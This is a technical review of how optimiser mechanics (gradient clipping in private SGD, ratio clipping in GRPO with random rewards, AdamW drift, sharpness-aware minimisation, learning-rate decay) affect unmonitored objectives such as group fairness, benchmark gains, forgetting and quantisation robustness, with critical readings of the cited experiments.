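*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) illustrates the bias with a single parameter x. The loss is the average of ½(x − a)² over three examples with a = −3, −3 and 9, so its minimum is at x = 1. The gradients there are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping them at a threshold of 1 gives 1, 1 and −1, which average 1/3 instead of zero. SGD therefore moves away from the minimum and settles around x = −2.5, where the clipped gradients are 0.5, 0.5 and −1 and average zero. If the unmonitored objective M is the loss on the third example, M rises from 32 to about 66.

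Clipping shifts the average gradient at the minimum away from zero because the gradients there are asymmetric, which is also why Adam's settling points are displaced. If the gradients were symmetric, clipping would shorten opposite ones equally and their average would stay at zero.

Chen, Wu and Hong extend this argument to points away from the minimum. If the sampling error ξ is symmetric and ‖G‖ is at most ¾c, the clipped gradient g̃ satisfies

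E[G·g̃] ≥ ‖G‖² · P(‖ξ‖ < c/4).

The average step then still descends, as long as some of the errors are short compared with the threshold. Symmetry alone does not guarantee descent. With two examples at a = −3 and 3 and a threshold of 1, every error has length 3, so the probability in the formula is zero. The clipped gradients cancel for every x between −2 and 2, so SGD diffuses through this interval with no average drift toward the minimum at 0.

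Asymmetry in the gradient distribution is not always harmful either. Suppose most examples are already well classified and have gradients spread symmetrically around zero, while the rest have gradients spread symmetrically around another vector. The combined distribution is skewed, but Chen, Wu and Hong show that clipping the gradients of the well-classified examples adds no bias.

To test how symmetric real gradients are, they projected gradients from private training on two datasets onto random two-dimensional planes. The projections were asymmetric at the start but soon became nearly symmetric. They argue that this explains why private SGD often works well even with a low clipping threshold. However, random projections of high-dimensional data often look symmetric even when the data are not, so the result is weak evidence of symmetry along any particular direction, such as one that matters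 only to a small subgroup.

One proposed correction is to add random noise to each gradient before clipping it. If the noise is much longer than the gradients, the average clipped result is nearly proportional to the original gradient, so the bias mostly disappears. The added noise also makes the update noisier.

### Differentially private SGD

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any training outcome. Differentially private SGD (DP-SGD) clips each example's gradient to length at most C, which limits how much any example can contribute to the update. It then sums the clipped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate to hide each example's remaining contribution, and divides by the batch size.

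Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, calculate how one such step affects a group of examples. This is the general one-step expansion with M set to the group's loss L_a. Let g_a and H_a be the gradient and Hessian of L_a, and let g_B be the batch gradient. A bar marks clipped quantities. The group's expected loss after the step is approximately the sum of three parts.

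| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SGD step | L_a − η g_a·G + ½η² E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B] |
| Clipping | η g_a·(G − Ḡ) + ½η² (E[ḡ_Bᵀ H_a ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ H_a g_B]) |
| Added noise | ½η² tr(H_a) C²σ² |

The noise term applies when the algorithm adds noise after averaging. If the algorithm adds noise before dividing by the batch size B, as described above, the term is smaller by a factor of B².

Clipping harms the group at first order when G − Ḡ, the part of the mean gradient that clipping removes, points along g_a. This harm and ordinary progress are both proportional to the learning rate η, while the harm from noise is proportional to η². Lowering η therefore reduces the harm from noise relative to progress, but not the first-order harm from clipping.

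Tran and colleagues argue that clipping does more harm to groups with longer gradients, and prove a condition under which this must happen. For two equally large groups, group a loses more than group b if

‖g_a‖ ≥ 6.7C + 4.3‖g_b‖.

If group a makes up 10% of the data, the two coefficients rise to about 26 and 24. The condition is sufficient but very hard to meet, and it assumes smooth, convex losses. A group can lose more from clipping without coming close to meeting it.

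The noise term is larger for groups with a larger Hessian trace. In a linear classifier with softmax outputs, an example's trace is proportional to ‖x‖²(1 − Σp²), where x is the input and the p are the predicted class probabilities. Noise therefore does the most harm to examples with large inputs and examples near the boundary between classes. Large inputs also produce large gradients, so clipping and noise can both harm the same group.

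### Errors in length and direction

Clipping each example's gradient changes both the length and the direction of the batch gradient. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2022) compares the two errors in networks trained on handwritten digits without privacy noise. Digit 8 made up only about 1% of the training set. One network's steps had the unclipped gradient's direction and the clipped gradient's length, while the other's had the clipped direction and the unclipped length.

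| Error in each step | Accuracy on digit 2 | Accuracy on digit 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% |

Accuracy was lower with direction errors than with length errors, by 2.2 percentage points on the common digit and 9.4 on the rare one. This fits the earlier example, where clipping each gradient slowed progress only on the rare example. But the comparison has no error bars, and it has no run without clipping, so it doesn't show how much either error lowers accuracy.

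Esipova and colleagues also derive the first-order harm from direction errors:

η ‖g_a‖ E[‖ḡ_B‖ (cos φ − cos φ̄)],

where φ and φ̄ are the angles between the group's gradient and the batch gradient before and after clipping. A group with long gradients loses little if clipping hardly turns the batch gradient away from its own. In a test on census data, this analysis closely predicted the difference in harm between two groups. The corresponding bound from Tran and colleagues was negative throughout training and so failed to detect any difference.

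The harm from a wrong direction depends on the length of the step, so the split between harm from length and harm from direction depends on which error is introduced first. Esipova and colleagues acknowledge this and give formulas for both orders.

### Scaling every gradient equally

One way to avoid direction errors is to multiply every example's gradient by the same factor C/Z, where Z is at least the length of the longest gradient. Bu and colleagues proposed this in 2021 to improve convergence, and their method discards any gradient longer than Z. Esipova and colleagues instead clip such gradients to length C and adjust Z during training, using a noisy count of the gradients that exceed it. Unlike some earlier remedies, their method doesn't require group labels.

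The tests used the digits, celebrity photographs (CelebA) and two census datasets (Adult and Dutch), with five random seeds each. The gap in the last column is the difference between how much accuracy two groups lose under private training. The comparison groups are digit 2, people without glasses, and women.

| Dataset and group | No privacy | DP-SGD | Adaptive scaling | Gap in points, DP-SGD → scaling |
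|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, digit 8 | 84.3% | 26.3% | 65.5% | 48.9 → 12.8 |
| CelebA, people with glasses | 89.7% | 74.0% | 84.5% | 6.4 → 3.6 |
| Adult, men | 80.5% | 69.9% | 80.7% | 6.9 → 0.0 |
| Dutch, men | 79.9% | 76.0% | 79.4% | 3.4 → 0.2 |

Both census datasets had a balance of men and women, which the researchers had created in one of them, so a group can lose more from private training without being underrepresented. Tran and colleagues' remedy, which adds penalties to equalise the effects of clipping and noise between groups, was less consistent. It reduced the gap to 1.4 points on the Dutch data but raised it to 7.9 on Adult.

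Part of the improvement may come from a higher learning rate rather than better directions. Adaptive scaling shortens the gradients, so Esipova and colleagues gave it a learning rate 10 times that of DP-SGD on the two image datasets and 20 times on Adult. DP-SGD reached only 89.0% on digit 2, which is low for such an easy task and suggests that it may have been learning too slowly. A fairer test would tune the learning rate separately for each method.

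Their measurements during training support the explanation more directly. Equal scaling nearly eliminated the estimated harm from direction errors but increased the harm from length errors and noise, and the final models were still better. They conclude that noise matters less because it has zero mean and tends to cancel. But the noise term adds up over steps wherever the group's Hessian trace is positive, so the results are stronger evidence that noise did little damage in these networks than that it cancelled.

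### Random rewards in reinforcement learning

Another form of clipping is common in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. In the popular algorithm GRPO, the model generates a group of responses to each problem. Each response's advantage A is the difference between its reward and the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes the tokens in a response more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

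GRPO limits how far these probabilities can move during repeated updates on the same responses. If r is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, the objective for that token is

min(rA, r̄A),

where r̄ is r restricted to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. The token stops contributing to the gradient once r rises above 1 + ε with a positive advantage, or falls below 1 − ε with a negative one. This restricts a probability ratio rather than the length of a gradient, but it can also bias the average update.

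One way to look for such a bias is to train with random rewards. If a coin toss decides every reward, the advantages average to zero whatever the model writes. The average unclipped gradient, computed at the model that wrote the responses, is then also zero, so any systematic improvement must come from something else.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose substantially from an initial 49.4%.

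| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random responses | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions appeared after the model's training data ended. Rewards for anything other than correct answers changed accuracy there by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

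Shao and colleagues propose that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 would reach the upper limit only at 1.08, so clipping never stops it from rising, although the lower limit of 0.72 restricts its fall. A token with a probability of 0.01 faces both limits, at 0.012 and 0.008. Clipping therefore leaves likely tokens more room to rise than unlikely ones.

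In Qwen2.5-Math, one such habit is writing Python code as part of the reasoning, without running it. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues also found that, before training, the model was right in 60.9% of its responses with code and 28.0% of those without. If these accuracies had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, about half the gain from random rewards, so more frequent code cannot be the whole explanation.

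### The dispute over the cause

A competing explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math's training data already contained the test problems, and later training made it more likely to reproduce their answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

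*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised answers to particular layers. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model answers it correctly only after training. This partly assumes what the tests are meant to explain, since a model could start answering a question correctly for other reasons.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested whether clipping explains the accuracy gains from random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on such rewards with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with clipping, which is strong evidence that the gains do not require it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens.

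The paper also argues theoretically that the unclipped learning signal is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction at its settings. This is much weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because the unclipped signal averages to zero under random rewards. If the ratio were 17 and the correction always pointed the same way, its accumulated effect would match the accumulated noise after about 17², or 290, independent responses, which a few training steps provide.

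Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination alone cannot explain the gains, because a stronger Llama model improved too. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. But this Llama had been distilled from another model, and both that model and the original Llama showed signs of contamination on MATH-500. A better argument is that a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model, which may also have seen the problems, did not make similar gains.

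Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models, which already answer most problems correctly. In their formula, for a group of G responses with n correct, random rewards reduce the correct responses' total advantage by an average of n(G − n)/G. Accurate rewards would have given them exactly that total, so random rewards give them no advantage on average. The formula can explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they improve.

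Other researchers question how general or how real the gains are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two tasks, both logic puzzles. The model almost never wrote code on either, so code reasoning cannot explain those gains. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithm and the evaluation. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least outperform better prompting of the original model, which requires no training. This matters because Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math's initial accuracy was very sensitive to the prompt.

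*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Better evidence shows that clipping systematically changes the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of how varied its responses are. In Chen and colleagues' runs, which all used random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it.

Even without clipping, random rewards can make entropy drift, because zero-mean noise has a second-order effect on it. For a model choosing between two outputs, Chen and colleagues calculate that expected entropy falls if each output's probability is between 0.176 and 0.824, and rises outside that range. Accuracy did not consistently track entropy, so a developer monitoring only accuracy could miss a steady loss of variety in the outputs.

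The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al.) recommends training with spurious rewards as a control. A run with random rewards can show how much of an apparent improvement occurs without information about which answers are correct.

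## Measuring the effect on objectives outside the training loss

Training usually changes an unmonitored objective M for several reasons at once. An experimenter can separate these causes by adding up how much each part of every update changed M, or by repeating part of the run with one cause removed. The first method divides the whole change in M among the causes, but only the second shows what would have happened without one of them.

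### Splitting each update

An AdamW update can be written as a sum of five parts. Let G be the mean gradient at the current step and Ḡ the average of past mean gradients, weighted as Adam weights past minibatch gradients. If ε is negligible, the parts are as follows.

| Part | Displacement |
|---|---|
| Descent along the mean gradient | −αG |
| Rescaling | αG − ηG/√v̂ |
| Momentum lag | −η(Ḡ − G)/√v̂ |
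| Sampling noise | −η(m̂ − Ḡ)/√v̂ |
| Weight decay | −ηλθ |

With α = −Δθ·G/‖G‖², the first row is the projection of the update onto the mean gradient, and the other four rows add up to the off-gradient component. Each part's contribution to the change in M is its dot product with the average of ∇M along the step, summed over all steps.

The split is partly a convention. For example, sampling noise enlarges v̂, so some of the noise's effect appears under rescaling. Finite step size changes ∇M along the step and the points at which the optimiser computes later gradients, but it has no row because it adds no separate displacement.

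### The path sum

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of sum to neural-network training in *LCA*, calling it Loss Change Allocation. They divided the change in the training loss among parameters instead of sources of motion, and also tracked the loss on individual classes. The method uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which the integral of a function's gradient along a path equals the change in the function between the path's ends.

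Estimating the change in loss from only the gradient at the start of each step is usually too inaccurate. In nine combinations of network and optimiser, the sum of these first-order estimates overstated the fall in training loss by between 75% and more than 4,000%. The estimates are too large because they ignore curvature. Along a direction with curvature h, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η lowers the loss by only 1 − ηh/2 times the first-order estimate. At ηh = 1.9, close to the edge of stability, the estimate is 20 times too large.

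Lan and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of each step with weights of 1, 4 and 1, and divided the step further where necessary. The total error then stayed below 0.3%.

Each of these gradients takes a lot of computation because it uses the whole training set. For a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the calculation took 18 to 20 seconds per training step on one GPU, or about 26 hours for 5,000 steps. The gradient of M can take much less computation if M is defined on a small test set, but separating sampling noise from descent still requires G. For a large language model, an experimenter would have to estimate G from a large sample and could measure only a random selection of steps.

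### What widely spaced checkpoints lose

Most training runs save the parameters only every few hundred or thousand steps. Integrating along the straight line between two checkpoints still gives the correct total change in M, because the total does not depend on the path. However, the division of that change between sources does depend on the path. Suppose M = xy and the parameters move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). If x moves first, the whole change comes from y; if y moves first, it comes from x. Along a straight line, half comes from each.

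Checkpoints also do not record how much each source moved the parameters. The training code can keep a running total for each source, but even these totals can be misleading. The earlier two-parameter model with label noise shows how much the interval matters. Let M be the imbalance u² − v², and start training at a minimiser with η = 0.1 and label errors of ±0.5. On average, the methods then divide the credit as follows.

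| Method | Share of the drift credited to label noise |
|---|---|
| First-order sum | Detects no drift |
| Corrected sum at every step | About 80% to 90% |
| Corrected sum over 200-step intervals | About 1% to 2% |
| Rerun without label noise | 100% |

The first-order sum fails because ∇M is perpendicular to every update, so the drift comes entirely from curvature. When computed at every step, the corrected sum attributes the remaining 10% to 20% to the mean gradient, although this gradient is non-zero only because earlier noise moved the parameters off the minimiser manifold. Over 200 steps, the noise displacements average to zero, so the mean gradient's corrections account for nearly all of the net movement. A path sum over coarse intervals can therefore fail to identify the cause even when it reproduces the total change exactly.

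### Rerunning with one source removed

A rerun starts two copies of training from the same parameters, optimiser buffers and data order. One continues as before, while the other continues with a change, such as no weight decay or much larger batches to reduce sampling noise. The difference in M between the two runs includes indirect effects that a path sum attributes to something else. Esipova and colleagues used a related design when they trained networks with only the length errors or only the direction errors caused by clipping.

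Removing a source often changes the speed of training. M may then differ because one copy has made more progress, so the experimenter should also compare the copies at equal training loss. The experimenter should repeat the comparison with several data orders, since shuffling alone can reverse a small difference. The effects of removing each source separately need not add up to the effect of removing them all.

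Experiments by Lan and colleagues show why a path sum needs this check. In ten runs of a ResNet on CIFAR-10, the first and last layers moved in directions that raised the training loss overall. Freezing the last layer at its initial values improved the final training loss, but freezing the first did not, because neighbouring layers then contributed less. In another network, the last layer's movement also raised the loss, but freezing it made the final result worse.

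They suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes in the others. To test this, they lowered its momentum so that the average age of its gradients fell from 9 steps to 0, while the other layers kept a momentum of 0.9. The last layer's contribution changed almost linearly from harmful to helpful, but neighbouring layers started to raise the loss. This is good evidence that momentum lag affected how much each layer contributed to reducing the loss, but not that removing the lag from one layer improves the whole network.

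### A dominant direction in a transformer's path

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) studied the whole training path of a small language model and argued that AdamW creates a persistent direction of travel. The 51-million-parameter model trained for 10,000 steps on simple stories, with two random seeds. In 10% of the training sequences, it had to recall a value paired with a codeword. Xu tested this skill at distances between the two that did not occur in training, so the test accuracy is an example of M, although the training loss included a closely related task.

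Xu saved the parameters every 200 steps and calculated the direction that accounted for the most squared displacement from the starting point. This direction, which Xu calls the backbone, accounted for 78% to 81% in every layer block. Early in training, the parameter change over 200 steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to 0.34 with the backbone, compared with about 0.0004 for the gradient of a single batch. Xu concluded that the direction comes from the optimiser accumulating updates rather than from individual gradients.

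However, a random walk would give almost the same concentration. Displacements at times s and t share all the steps up to the earlier time, so in a space with many dimensions their inner product is proportional to the smaller of s and t. If the steps have equal typical size, the leading direction then accounts for 8/π², or 81%, of the squared displacement. When Xu scales every displacement to the same length, the first direction accounts for about 71% and the second for about 12%, compared with about 70% and 13% for the random walk.

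Some alignment between the backbone and the 200-step updates is also built in, because the backbone is computed from those updates. In a random walk with 50 intervals, the first interval has a cosine of about 0.2 with the leading direction, and later intervals have smaller cosines. Xu's peak of 0.34 is higher, but a random walk whose steps grow and shrink with the learning rate could also exceed 0.2.

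The leading directions before and after step 4,000 had a cosine of 0.32 in both seeds, which points to systematic motion because independent random walks in 25 million dimensions would have a cosine close to zero. Some persistent influence must therefore have acted in both phases, but this comparison does not identify its source.

### What the single-batch gradients can show

The mean gradient can align more strongly with the backbone than single-batch gradients do. Suppose the mean gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the backbone, and the sampling noise is ten times as long as the mean gradient. A single-batch gradient has an average cosine of only about 0.01 with the backbone, but the sum of 200 such gradients has a cosine of about 0.08, even under plain SGD.

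The strength of this objection depends on the single-batch alignment, for which Xu gives two values in different passages. One is about 0.0004, which is what chance would give in a layer block of 3.1 million parameters. The other is 0.008 to 0.012, about 20 times chance. The higher value would fit the example above. For noise to reduce a cosine of 0.1 to 0.0004, it would have to be 250 times as long as the mean gradient, which is much less plausible.

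Averaging the signed alignment over many fresh batches at a fixed checkpoint would settle whether gradients point along the backbone on average. The same measurement should also be made after dividing the gradients by Adam's denominators, because this rescaling can turn a mean gradient that barely points along the backbone into an update that clearly does.

Weight decay also complicates the interpretation. Xu used λ = 0.5, five times the 0.1 typical for large language models. Over the full run, decay alone would shrink the starting weights to less than a tenth of their original size. Xu measured displacement from the starting weights, so this shrinkage adds a component in the same direction to every checkpoint's displacement.

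Xu also doubled the weight of the codeword task in the loss at step 4,000. The 200-step updates reversed direction along the backbone around step 5,100, which could be due to either the new loss weights or decay undoing earlier movement. The local direction of travel had already begun to turn away from the early backbone before the loss weights changed. A run that kept the old weights past step 4,000 would help separate these explanations.

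### Changing the optimiser in Xu's model

Xu replaced AdamW with SGD to test whether the structure depended on the optimiser. After 4,000 steps, validation loss was 1.59 for AdamW, 5.10 for SGD with momentum and 8.12 for SGD without momentum. Between steps 600 and 2,000, one direction accounted for about 100% of the squared displacement under SGD and 61.5% under AdamW. The SGD paths therefore lacked AdamW's additional directions.

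Weight decay can explain most of this result. If the weights started with a standard deviation of 0.02, as is usual for GPT-2, their initial norm was about 100. Weight decay alone would then produce the following displacements between steps 600 and 2,000.

| SGD run | Measured displacement | Predicted from decay alone |
|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 40.2 | 40 |
| With momentum | 54.2 | 55 |

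Weight decay would also leave the momentum run with a weight norm below 0.3 by step 2,000. This is consistent with its weights moving 0.26 units over the next 400 steps, so they had probably almost vanished. Xu tried to compare the optimisers at equal loss, but AdamW's loss passed through the relevant range before its first checkpoint at step 200. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of Adam's rescaling.

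Xu also varied β₂, which controls how slowly Adam's running average of squared gradients decays. Lowering it from 0.99 to 0.80 reduced the leading direction's share from about 69% to 64% and the best codeword accuracy from 95.1% to 68.2%. This is better evidence that an optimiser setting affected M, because training still worked at both values.

At β₂ = 0, the displacement grew more than a thousandfold and the best accuracy fell to 0.5%. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0, Adam divides an average gradient by the size of the latest one, so steps become enormous whenever the latest gradient is close to zero. We can therefore learn little about ordinary Adam from this run. Xu's two tables are also inconsistent about the alignment of the run's updates, which fell from about 0.23 to 0.10 in one table and hardly changed in the other.

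### The codeword task

In the main runs, language loss fell steadily from about 10 to 1.2 while codeword accuracy rose and fell repeatedly. Accuracy ranged from 40% to 78% with one seed and from 20% to 67% with the other, then settled below 20% late in training. A developer watching only the language loss would have missed both the swings and the decline.

The displacement between peaks and troughs of accuracy was mostly perpendicular to the backbone, which accounted for only about 4% to 10% of the displacement's squared length. So even if the backbone is a systematic effect of AdamW, it does not explain most of the change in this M. A path sum using the gradient of the codeword loss would measure the contributions directly, but Xu did not calculate one.

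Xu then resumed training from the final checkpoint with a higher learning rate and empty optimiser buffers. In the first seed, accuracy rose from 16% to 78% within 1,000 steps, then fell to 28% by step 2,000 as the learning rate declined. In the second seed, accuracy reached only 36% to 42%. The codeword task had the same weight as in the second half of the original run, so the new loss weights cannot explain the recovery. But the restart changed both the learning rate and the buffers, so their effects cannot be separated.

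### Equal pretraining loss, different models

The comparisons above follow one model through training. Another way to look for changes that the loss doesn't show is to compare models with the same loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using synthetic text whose lowest possible loss they could calculate. They trained models to predict missing words, then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations to identify grammatical features of the text.

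| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained with AdamW | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Same, with an adversarial objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact word probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The adversarial objective, by design, made the representations less useful while preserving the pretraining loss. This shows that models with nearly equal losses can differ greatly in the usefulness of their representations, but not that two standard optimisers produce such a difference.

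Their comparison over training time is closer to an ordinary training run. After the pretraining loss had almost stopped falling, further AdamW training raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on one dataset and 4.0 on another, while the trace of the Hessian fell. Larger models also performed better at nearly equal loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points across three datasets.

Liu, Xie and colleagues also prove that minibatch noise can cause such a drift under SGD. Once a model predicts the true word probabilities exactly, this noise moves it along the minimiser manifold toward a smaller Hessian trace, as artificial label noise does. The theorem applies to SGD started at a global minimiser, in the limit as η goes to zero, whereas the experiments used AdamW. The results therefore do not establish that this drift caused the gains.

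### Forgetting after fine-tuning

The loss of a finished model does not show how much it will lose when developers modify it later. If fine-tuning moves the parameters by Δ, and the pretraining gradient is negligible, the pretraining loss rises by approximately

½ ΔᵀHΔ,

where H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss. Two models with equal losses can therefore forget different amounts if their curvature along Δ differs.

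*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. SAM first moves the weights a short distance uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies the resulting update to the original weights. It is designed to favour weights whose surroundings also have a low loss.

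Fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss of a 60-million-parameter model, pretrained on 192 billion tokens, by about 0.5 when it had been pretrained with AdamW and 0.1 when it had been pretrained with SAM. Both versions were fine-tuned with a wide range of learning rates. They were compared at equal loss on the fine-tuning data, so the smaller increase with SAM was not due to learning less of the new task.

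Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile, so SAM might still have helped only because it trained more slowly. Watts and colleagues also compared checkpoints with equal pretraining loss. SAM models consistently forgot less, and on three of the five fine-tuning datasets AdamW models became more fragile once their pretraining loss fell to around 3.43. This is strong evidence that SAM reduced forgetting for a reason other than slower progress. But SAM explicitly steers training toward flat regions, so the result does not show that ordinary AdamW motion produces the same benefit.

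### Learning rates and the final decay

Watts and colleagues also changed only the learning-rate schedule under AdamW. Higher peak rates gave a lower pretraining loss after the model was fine-tuned to a given level on the code task, even when the model was worse before fine-tuning. Shortening the final decay had a similar effect. A decay over the last 20% of training gave the best model before fine-tuning, but a decay over the last 5%, the shortest they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning on code.

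These results fit the theory that a high learning rate limits sharpness and that the final decay relaxes the limit. They also fit Yano and colleagues' finding that models trained with decay end in sharper regions. However, Watts and colleagues compared models at equal pretraining loss only for SAM. The schedules changed both curvature and how far training had progressed, so the experiments do not show that curvature was the reason for less forgetting.

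Direct measurements only partly support the explanation. Curvature along the fine-tuning displacement Δ was lower after SAM and fell steadily as the peak learning rate rose. But the formula ½ΔᵀHΔ usually overestimated the increase in loss, especially after long pretraining or fine-tuning at high learning rates. Δ also differed between models because each fine-tuning run started from different weights.

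At a larger scale, Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion with either SAM or the standard recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM model scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). After fine-tuning to equal loss on the new data, it had forgotten 31% less on one mathematics dataset, 22% less on another and 35% less on instructions, but no less on music data. The final phase used the same data for both models, so the optimiser is the likely cause of the difference, though the benefit depends on the task.

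### Robustness to quantisation

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which moves it to the nearest value on a grid. If the grid spacing is q and the rounding errors are independent, they raise the loss by about

(q²/24) tr(H).

Halving the Hessian trace would therefore halve the loss increase from quantisation. The increase also depends on the spacing between quantisation levels. Many methods set this spacing from the largest weight in each group, so an optimiser can affect the increase through weight size as well as curvature.

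In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, 4-bit quantisation after 24 billion training tokens raised the loss by 0.14 for models trained with AdamW and 0.08 for those trained with SAM. After much longer training, the damage was two to three times smaller with SAM than with AdamW. Higher peak learning rates also reduced the damage, including the highest they tried, ten times the rate that gave the best model before quantisation. Decaying the learning rate over the last 10% of training was better than over the last 20%.

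SAM also reduced the damage from independent random noise added to every weight. This is evidence that SAM makes models less sensitive to weight changes in general, because the noise does not depend on a quantisation grid or on the largest weights. In the billion-parameter experiment, the SAM model lost 40% less benchmark performance under 4-bit quantisation than the standard model.

SAM normally needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the computation in training. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, propose a version for Muon that chooses the uphill movement from the previous step's gradient, so it needs only one extra gradient over the whole run. In their experience, moving the weights in a random direction instead did not work.

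Adam's settings may also affect robustness, because the effect of β₂ on sharpness reverses between large and small batches. To avoid sharp regions, Cattaneo and Shigida suggest keeping β₁ and β₂ close together for large batches and setting β₂ much higher than β₁ for small ones. They place the transition around a batch size of tr(Σ)/‖G‖² and report that language-model experiments support the predicted directions. Quantising models that have equal pretraining loss and differ only in β₂ would test whether the difference in sharpness matters for this M.

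### Matching the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers

The fine-tuning optimiser can matter as much as the model's sensitivity, because it determines the displacement Δ. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained one small GPT-2 with AdamW and another with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimisers. This crossed design can show whether an optimiser always leads to less forgetting or does so only with a particular starting model.

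On mathematics, instructions and code, each model forgot least when fine-tuned with its own pretraining optimiser, while performing as well or better on the new task. Neither optimiser was better for both models. The comparison covered a range of learning rates and included intermediate checkpoints, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the pattern. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more.

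Before fine-tuning, the two models already differed more on other data than on their pretraining data.

| Data | Loss after AdamW | Loss after Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text (pretraining) | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Instructions | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Mathematics | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
| Code | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

The gaps on other data are seven to nine times the gap on web text. This suggests that Muon changed more than how fast the training loss fell. But losses on unfamiliar data can also fall faster than the pretraining loss as a model improves. An earlier Muon checkpoint with a web-text loss of exactly 3.010 would make a cleaner comparison.

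Liu, Wang and Zhang attribute the interaction to the internal activations that each optimiser favours. AdamW produced sparser inputs to the model's layers, while Muon spread the weights more evenly across directions. They also tried optimisers based on other norms, and those designed to favour sparse inputs produced them, which supports a link between the update rule and the activations. The link from activations to forgetting is less certain because it relies on a simplified theory.

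Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW, gave a partial check. AdamW again gave a better balance between learning mathematics and retaining general abilities than Muon or the low-rank method LoRA. Without a comparable Muon-pretrained model, this result cannot show whether AdamW suited the starting model or was better for the task.

The same crossed design could be used to measure refusals of harmful requests instead of loss on general text. Springer and colleagues measured how much different fine-tuning datasets damaged such behaviour, but comparing datasets does not isolate the optimiser's effect. Fine-tuning models that start with equal pretraining loss and equal refusal rates would show whether the optimiser affects how easily later training removes the behaviour. Another gap is an experiment that varies only weight decay. The closest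 comparison so far is Musat's grokking simulation, in which reducing the weight norm improved test accuracy while the training loss stayed at zero.
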